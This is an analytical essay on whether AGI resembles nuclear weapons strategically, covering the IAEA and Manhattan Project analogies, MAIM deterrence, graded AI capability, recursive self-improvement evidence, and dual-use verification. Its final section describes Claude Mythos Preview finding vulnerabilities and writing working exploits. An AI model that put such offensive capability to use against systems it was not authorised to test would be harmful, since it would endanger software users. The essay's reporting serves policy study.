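# How AGI differs from nuclear weapons as a strategic object

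## What is compared, and who compares it

A strategic object is something whose possession or use changes what states can do to one another, so states plan around it. Nuclear weapons have been the standard example since 1945. Governments, AI companies and scholars now often put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class, and many of them borrow policies from the comparison, such as a crash program like the one that produced the first bombs, an international inspectorate, or deterrence between rivals. Whether these policies make sense for AI depends on whether it shares the properties of nuclear weapons that made them work.

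The comparison concerns nuclear weapons as instruments of strategy. The use of AI in systems that warn of a nuclear attack and control the launch of weapons is a related but separate subject, with its own literature and diplomacy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, never AI, must decide on a nuclear launch. People can hold that view whether or not they think AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

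### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a fissile atom, the nucleus releases energy and typically two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. With enough material packed closely enough, this chain reaction multiplies so fast that the material explodes. Making the material is the hard part. A state must enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states could do either on an industrial scale. The physics was harder to hide, as Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The scientists of the Manhattan Project,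 the American wartime program that built the first bombs, knew before their first test that no single secret would keep other countries from following.

That test took place in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. Panda points out that more than 300 American bombers had burned Tokyo that March, killing more than 100,000 people, whereas a single aircraft with a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. The Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to work toward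 disarmament.

The bomb also changed the purpose of armed forces. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that their chief purpose had been to win wars and would now be to avert them. Deterrence averts war by making a state expect that attacking would bring a punishment worse than anything it could gain. This requires the victim to be able to hit back after a first attack, which strategists call a secure second strike. When both sides have this ability, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), which the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. "Counterforce" attacks, which military planners have long considered, could undermine MAD by crippling an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them.

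### Advanced AI

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, computers repeatedly run the model on vast amounts of data, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies of the model at once as their hardware allows. Running the model is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, a term for both the computing work and the specialized chips that do it. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change.

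Frontier AI means the most capable general models existing at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for AGI, and The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) even says that nobody knows how to define it. People would disagree about whether a system was AGI if it outperformed most professionals at most desk work but still failed at some of it. There has been no similar dispute about whether a working nuclear device was a bomb.

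### Who makes the comparison, and who objects

The clearest official example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American national security. The report made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In the top one, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

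AI companies have drawn more on the example of nuclear inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They proposed oversight instead, writing that superintelligence efforts will probably need "something like an IAEA" (quoted in the International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). For efforts above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also held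 up the IAEA as an example, but they disagree with him.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the idea of deterrence to AI. It proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, alongside efforts to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes a similar case for a general audience, arguing that a country on the verge of superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals. Other supporters draw more modest conclusions from the comparison. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) discusses President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, given after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, and argues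 for clear federal rules on AI.

Many critics of the analogy work on nuclear policy or international security. Horowitz and Kahn object that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it has no input as easy to withhold as fissile material, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree. Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more than the similarities and would put norms of behavior ahead of attempts to restrict the technology. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda explained the problems with the analogy in Foreign Affairs in 2026. In a podcast episode that year, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they add that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies, including the Manhattan Project, are misdirecting policy when the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. An article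 from the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical force.

Others take a middle position. More than 60 specialists met at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, and the organization summed up their view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete". The Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* likewise finds lessons in nuclear history but no blueprints.

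Some of this disagreement seems to arise because the two sides are discussing different kinds of AI. MAIM concerns superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn write mostly about AI that businesses and armed forces can use now. They allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. An argument can therefore show that the comparison fails for frontier AI without showing that it fails for later systems, and a proposal designed for superintelligence may be a poor guide to earlier systems.

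### What scholars have used the comparison for

The widest survey of academic work on the comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "atoms for peace". She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and found more through their reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, and works without recommendations, which left 43. Nearly everyone in this sample had already found nuclear history worth using, so the review shows what the comparison is good for but cannot measure how many scholars accept it.

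Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas. One is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 through the first attempts at control. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind. Several works examine the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to cement American dominance.

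Another group of works, including MAIM, deals with international security and strategy. These works tend to use "technology race" rather than "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI serves the entire economy. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of coming first. In their model, investment in safety can raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

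The IAEA appears most often, and gets the most criticism, in work on international institutions and agreements. Most authors who discuss it stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and many would combine functions from several existing bodies. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. After studying the successes and failures of nuclear arms control verification, he argues that verification for AI might become no harder than what inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in time.

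The remaining works concern domestic safety regulation and are the most optimistic. They borrow, for instance, the principle that a developer must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and the special liability rules that legislators wrote for nuclear operators. These precedents come from nuclear power. Regulators can learn a good deal from reactor safety even if AI is nothing like a weapon, so we can infer little about AI as a strategic object from the success of this work.

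Hatz's central finding is that the analogy is useful in several ways that do not require a close likeness. Theories of deterrence and stability give analysts the vocabulary to describe competition over AI precisely, including where it differs from the Cold War. The analogy also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson against agreements that lock in one country's lead, and learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. Finally, the analogy widens the range of options that people will discuss, since officials in the 1940s seriously considered giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in existence.

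This answers critics who think a list of differences invalidates the comparison. The answer is most convincing when the comparison serves as a warning, because the lesson is often a difference. Borrowed vocabulary needs more care, because a word like "deterrence" implies conditions, such as forces that survive a first strike, and a reader may assume that those conditions hold for AI too. A precedent for a policy option shows that serious people once considered the idea, but not that it would work. Hatz herself notes that moving a nuclear policy directly to AI requires close similarity, and a Manhattan Project for AGI or an IAEA for superintelligence would be that kind of transfer.

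### Testing a borrowed strategy

Direct transfer can be tested fairly simply. Suppose a prescription P worked for the bomb because the bomb had some property Q.

1. Identify the Q that made P work for nuclear weapons.
2. Ask whether AI has Q.
3. If AI lacks Q, ask whether something else could do Q's job. If nothing can, P fails for AI.

The NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring finished warheads to anyone. A warhead is a physical object that exists in limited numbers, and a state that gives one away no longer has it. Klyman and Piliero add that finished weapons are difficult to transfer, that large movements of nuclear assets across borders are relatively easy to notice, and that intelligence agencies closely watch the few nuclear states. A transfer therefore moves something scarce and traceable.

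The nearest AI counterpart to a finished warhead is a file of model weights. A sender can transmit the file across a border over a network and still keep the original, and the recipient can make more copies, so a ban on transfer alone would fail. A ban might work if it were backed by another safeguard, such as security strict enough that the file never leaves guarded servers, or control over the chips a recipient would need to run the model at scale.

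The test also shows why counting similarities and differences settles so little. Klyman and Piliero list ten of each for nuclear weapons and AI. Two of the similarities are that both pose catastrophic risks and both have military applications, but neither explains why a ban on moving warheads was workable. One of the differences, that AI can resemble human intelligence, doesn't explain it either.

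Finding the right Q is the difficult part. Hatz reports Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's point that the nuclear age is a single case. Panda adds that specialists still dispute the nature of deterrence and the consequences of proliferation. Even the warhead ban has more than one possible explanation. It may have held mainly because nuclear states did not want to give their weapons away. Q would then be the owner's self-interest, and the question for AI would be whether developers want to keep their models to themselves. Horowitz and Kahn think commercial incentives encourage developers to share them, since companies profit from making their models widely available.

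## A bomb is had or not had; AI capability comes in degrees

Several strategies that governments might borrow from the nuclear age may depend on a sharp line between having a bomb and not having one. A government can race to cross such a line first, or forbid a rival to cross it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such line.

1. A first nuclear weapon has "binary" strategic value, because even the oldest and least sophisticated bomb has enormous consequences for international politics.
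2. Other technologies lack this property. An obsolete aircraft carrier, machine gun or combustion engine does not transform its owner's position.
3. AI resembles those technologies, because its usefulness depends on how well it performs and not on the mere fact that it exists.
4. Advanced AI already has strategic value short of superintelligence, so states gain from it well before any decisive breakthrough.

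They conclude that acquiring AI is a different kind of event from acquiring nuclear weapons. The premise about the bomb carries much of the weight, and "binary" could mean at least four things in it:

- a physical threshold: an explosive chain reaction either occurs or does not;
- a possession threshold: a state either has a usable bomb or does not;
- a strategic threshold: a few crude bombs are enough to change how other states treat their owner;
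- saturation: once a state has a secure second strike, more warheads add little.

A state can have nuclear weapons without getting their full strategic effect. South Africa built six bombs in secret during the 1980s and later dismantled them. Other governments could only suspect that the arsenal existed, so it did less to change their behavior than one they were sure of would have done.

### The physical threshold

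Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so that one fission leads on average to k^n fissions in the nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. After 1,000 generations, one fission has led on average to about 0.00004 fissions in the latest generation if k is 0.99, and to about 21,000 if k is 1.01. In a bomb, k is closer to 2, and some 80 generations are enough to split the nuclei in roughly a kilogram of uranium in about a microsecond.

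The size of a nuclear explosion is still a matter of degree. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was clearly a nuclear explosion, though by most estimates it released less than a kiloton, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

Ordinary AI training has no comparable event. Instead, models gradually succeed more often on harder tasks. The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

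Performance near the horizon is patchy. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even for one model and one kind of work, it would be hard to name the point at which the model "had" the ability.

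### Possession is blurred for bombs too

The contrast looks weaker when we consider nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one. Latency also comes in degrees, since one state may need weeks and another several years.

For a long time, the usual test of whether a state had become a nuclear power was whether it had exploded a device. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a 'Nuclear Weapon State'?*, examined an alternative that had become more popular among analysts, which counts a state as a nuclear power once it has a "significant quantity" of fissile material. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a first bomb might require. Hymans thought it would be a serious mistake to replace the explosion test with this standard. The unit is also a little imprecise. *A Nuanced Approach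 to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), a letter agreeing with Hymans's conclusion, describes a significant quantity as usually meaning enough material for several bombs.

Japan shows the trouble with counting material. It owns more than 40 metric tons of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is about 5,000 significant quantities, yet other governments do not plan around a Japanese nuclear arsenal. Japan would still need a weapon design, a way to deliver it, and a political decision to abandon decades of policy.

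Counting tests is also an unreliable way to tell which countries have the bomb. Israel has never openly tested a nuclear weapon, but nearly everyone believes it has them. India tested a device in 1974 but refrained from making weapons until the late 1980s, according to Jo and Gartzke, who compiled a dataset on nuclear proliferation. They therefore record possession separately from the pursuit of a weapon.

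Iran's case is the most consequential. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* recounts how the Iranian official Ali Akbar Salehi compared the country's nuclear work to making car parts, saying Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each for its own purpose. The paper also quotes former US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who both called Iran a threshold state. Rubio cited Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent uranium-235. Weapons designers generally want about 90 percent, but reaching 60 percent takes most of the enrichment work needed to get there.

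Horowitz and Kahn support their first premise with the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. The strikes do suggest that the attackers cared a great deal about whether Iran got a bomb. But Iran had no bomb at the time, so the strikes also show that a state's nuclear progress can lead to war before the state has a bomb.

AI still differs from nuclear weapons in this respect, but the difference is narrower. Analysts disagree about how close Iran or Japan is to a bomb and how close is too close, but they agree on what a bomb is. There is no such agreement on what would count as AGI.

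### AGI as a threshold

The most detailed definition of AGI comes from a paper led by Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on MAIM. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to an overall score, and 100 percent means AGI.

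*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports scores of 27 percent for GPT-4, from 2023, and 58 percent for GPT-5. Progress was uneven, with auditory processing rising from 0 to 60 percent while speed stayed at 30. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are more useful for showing how the scale works than where AI stands.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to using the arithmetic mean, because a high score on one ability can hide the fact that another is missing entirely. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90 percent. If the missing ability were long-term memory, the system might be unable to continue a project from one week to the next. The geometric mean of the same ten scores would be zero. The choice of average therefore determines whether this system counts as nearly AGI or far from it, and no experiment can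 settle which average is right.

Other definitions put the threshold for AGI in different places. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how one group of researchers saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4's success on new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The same model scored 27 percent on the later scale. Another group proposed levels of AGI that rate the depth of a system's performance separately from its breadth.

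Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, whichever definition of AGI we choose. People care about AGI because of what they expect it to do to the world, but they have to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely linked to those effects. Businesses must redesign their work and institutions must adapt before a capable system changes much. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, which was easy to recognize and had immediate consequences.

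Their argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for uses that need little cooperation from anyone else. An intelligence agency could use a better hacking system against its targets within days, and an AI company could use a better research system to develop its next model.

### What a lead is worth

A state's first bomb gives it a new kind of threat, the ability to destroy a city with a single weapon, while most improvements in AI add to abilities that a rival also has. It is harder to establish how much a first bomb changes the way other states treat its owner. Nobody has invaded North Korea since its 2006 test, but nobody had invaded it in the preceding half-century either, when its alliance with China and its artillery near Seoul helped protect it.

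Suppose two countries' AI improves at the same exponential rate, with one country L months ahead. If capability doubles every D months, the leader has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capability. For a six-month lead, that ratio is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, if capability doubles every four months, and 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, if it doubles every twelve months.

A six-month lead can be large in one ability and modest in another. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has a time horizon about 2.7 times its rival's, or between 2.2 and 3.4 times across the interval. Progress is slower when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*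 finds that their time horizon under this restriction has doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes for models like GPT-5.5. At that rate, the same lead gives a time horizon only about 1.4 times as long.

An AI system that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long is also not necessarily 2.8 times as powerful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

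Measurement gets harder as models improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar point with companies' internal data. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

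If a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of a nuclear arsenal, a country that had 1,000 warheads would have 100 left, and one that had 2,000 would have 200. Either number could devastate the attacker's largest cities. Doubling an arsenal of that size therefore changes little compared with acquiring a first warhead. This holds only if enough warheads survive. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands, partly because planners who wanted to destroy the other side's missiles needed more weapons as the number of missiles grew.

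The benefit of better AI seems to level off task by task. Once a system translates routine documents without errors, a better one adds little to that work. Horowitz and Kahn rely on a similar idea when they suggest that open-weight models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses, many criminal ones, and core military functions such as intelligence and predictive maintenance. When opponents compete, however, the capability each side needs changes as the other improves. A defender whose AI finds most flaws in its software may still lose to an attacker whose AI finds one the defender missed. A secure second strike limits the value of more warheads, but nobody has identified a comparable level of general AI capability beyond which a further lead stops mattering.

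### Self-improvement as a possible step

Horowitz and Kahn treat superintelligence as an exception. The usual proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better successor.

This process could have a threshold that resembles k = 1. Suppose capability first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. If f is 1, growth is exponential. If f is 1.1, the doublings slow down. If f is 0.8, they take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.56 months and so on, and even infinitely many would fit into 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. Something would limit the process before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. But a small change in f would still make the difference between an ordinary technology race and an explosive one.

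The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

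The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its expectations in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would, roughly, rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but these are not independent confirmations, because METR's assessment was its biggest single source of evidence.

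Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress as of October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

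The remark does not necessarily contradict the report. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and people could still do much of that work. AI could also contribute a lot without raising the overall pace, if each advance is harder to find than the last. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it is based on measurements, though it may already have been out of date by late November.

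The combined evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading company. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats whether this acceleration will feed on itself as a separate question. For that to happen, better AI has to supply more research labor, the labor has to increase total research effort even without more chips, and the effort has to produce better AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than before. The second remains the main doubt, because experiments need compute and a shortage of it could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore now considers early automation of AI research much more likely, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely.

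Even people who expect a sudden jump in AI capability do not know where it lies on the scales we can measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

AI might give one side a sudden strategic advantage even if the technology improves smoothly. In the lead-time model, a leader six months ahead is 8 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every two months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability grew fast enough, rivals could therefore experience the leader's advantage as a sudden step, unless they found a way to shorten the lead.

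### Red lines and races

A red line is a warning that a particular act will bring a particular response. It works best when both sides can tell where the line is, which was already difficult with nuclear weapons. Hymans and Gratias (2013) contrast President Obama's line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. Iran could cross Netanyahu's line while staying well short of Obama's.

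Governments can still draw a red line on a graded quantity if they agree on a number. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent. The cap made sense because inspectors could measure enrichment, and physicists knew how much more work it would take to get from that level to a weapon. AI has no capability score whose relation to danger is as well understood. If capability doubles every four months, it rises by about 19 percent in a month, which is hardly enough to justify a crisis, but 64-fold in two years. A government waiting for an unmistakable violation might never see a month that stood out.

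Limits on actions or inputs look more promising. States could agree, for instance, not to exceed a certain amount of compute in a training run, or not to let AI systems conduct AI research without human approval. Such limits would be somewhat arbitrary, and as algorithms improved, developers could build more capable systems within a fixed compute limit. But these limits would give governments something more definite to argue about than whether a system is AGI. Any threat to sabotage a rival's project would also need a definite line.

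The Commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI spoke of "racing to and acquiring" it, as though there were a single moment of acquisition. If capability grows steadily, a follower six months behind will have the leader's current capability in six months, but the leader will have moved on by then. The leader's advantage then depends on what it can do in the meantime, especially whether it can do anything the follower cannot later undo. It also depends on how quickly the leader puts new systems to use. A country that is six months ahead in the laboratory but takes a year longer to adopt new systems in its armed forces and industry will be six months behind in practice.

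## Civilian and military uses of the same technology

Both AI and nuclear technology have civilian and military uses. Hatz found that scholars usually list this as a similarity between them. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal told the US State Department that developing atomic power and developing the bomb involved largely the same steps. The committee concluded that inspections alone would not stop governments from building bombs, and proposed international control, an idea the Baruch Plan later took up.

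Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the United Nations began Atoms for Peace, a program through which the United States shared reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully. India showed how loosely such a promise could be interpreted. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and exploded a device in May 1974, calling it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label had some precedent, since both superpowers had tested nuclear explosives for excavation.

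### Two measures of dual use

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, propose two measures for comparing dual-use technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can extend it to new tasks. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. When integration is high, close inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

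Nuclear technology is niche, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. A large power reactor uses about 20 metric tons of fuel a year, enriched to between 4 and 5 percent uranium-235. Making that fuel takes roughly 120,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, while making enough 90 percent uranium for a first bomb takes about 5,000. A plant that fuels one reactor could therefore supply more than 20 bombs a year, once its operators had rearranged the centrifuges. A 1963 American intelligence estimate found that the early stages of a plutonium weapons program were scarcely distinguishable from those of a peaceful one.

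Klyman and Piliero seem to disagree, because they see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear work. The two accounts mostly fit together if we separate the plant from the material. An enrichment plant looks much the same from outside whatever it makes, but an inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample of the product. Klyman and Piliero go too far in writing that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France recycles plutonium into reactor fuel. Still, inspectors can identify and weigh separated plutonium, and a warhead is plainly a weapon.

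Nuclear technology is unusually isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Reactors supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and nuclear weapons serve a narrow set of missions. Inspectors at a nuclear plant therefore learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but the secrets they wanted to protect were nuclear. They also thought inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

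### Where frontier AI falls

Civilian and military uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. The same model can write a program, find flaws in it and exploit them. An inspector with the model's weights would find nothing in them comparable to uranium's enrichment level. Testing the model would show its capabilities, but not how its owner intends to use them.

Civilian and military uses of AI are becoming deeply integrated. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a single cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check one training run, a monitor might need data on the chips, how they connect and what they are computing. The same data could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and how a leading company organizes its most valuable work.

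Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but they are extrapolating from other technologies, and the fit is imperfect. They tested their theory on 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms and excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. AI arguably belongs in the excluded group. Only five of the 24 cases fell in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, still produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, although that treaty has serious verification problems.

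How easily military and civilian uses can be told apart may also change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so the United States could tell them apart without inspections. Some military AI may also become easier to distinguish from civilian AI. An inspector with access to a model trained on classified sensor data to guide a missile would recognize it as military. General models seem unlikely to become easier to classify, since much of their value comes from doing many kinds of work.

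### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide what to do with a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to attack software it could not separate from the ability to defend it. The model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

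The researchers' method helps explain why civilian and military uses are hard to separate. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to check. When it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration attack and the steps to reproduce it. A maintainer can use this report to confirm and fix the flaw, and a criminal can use it to break in.

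Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Working from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Opus 4.6 was briefly more useful to defenders than to attackers, but only because it was not yet good enough at exploiting flaws.

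Anthropic responded by choosing who could use the model rather than which uses to allow. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations, but acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need such tools. General release would require highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic believed no developer yet had.

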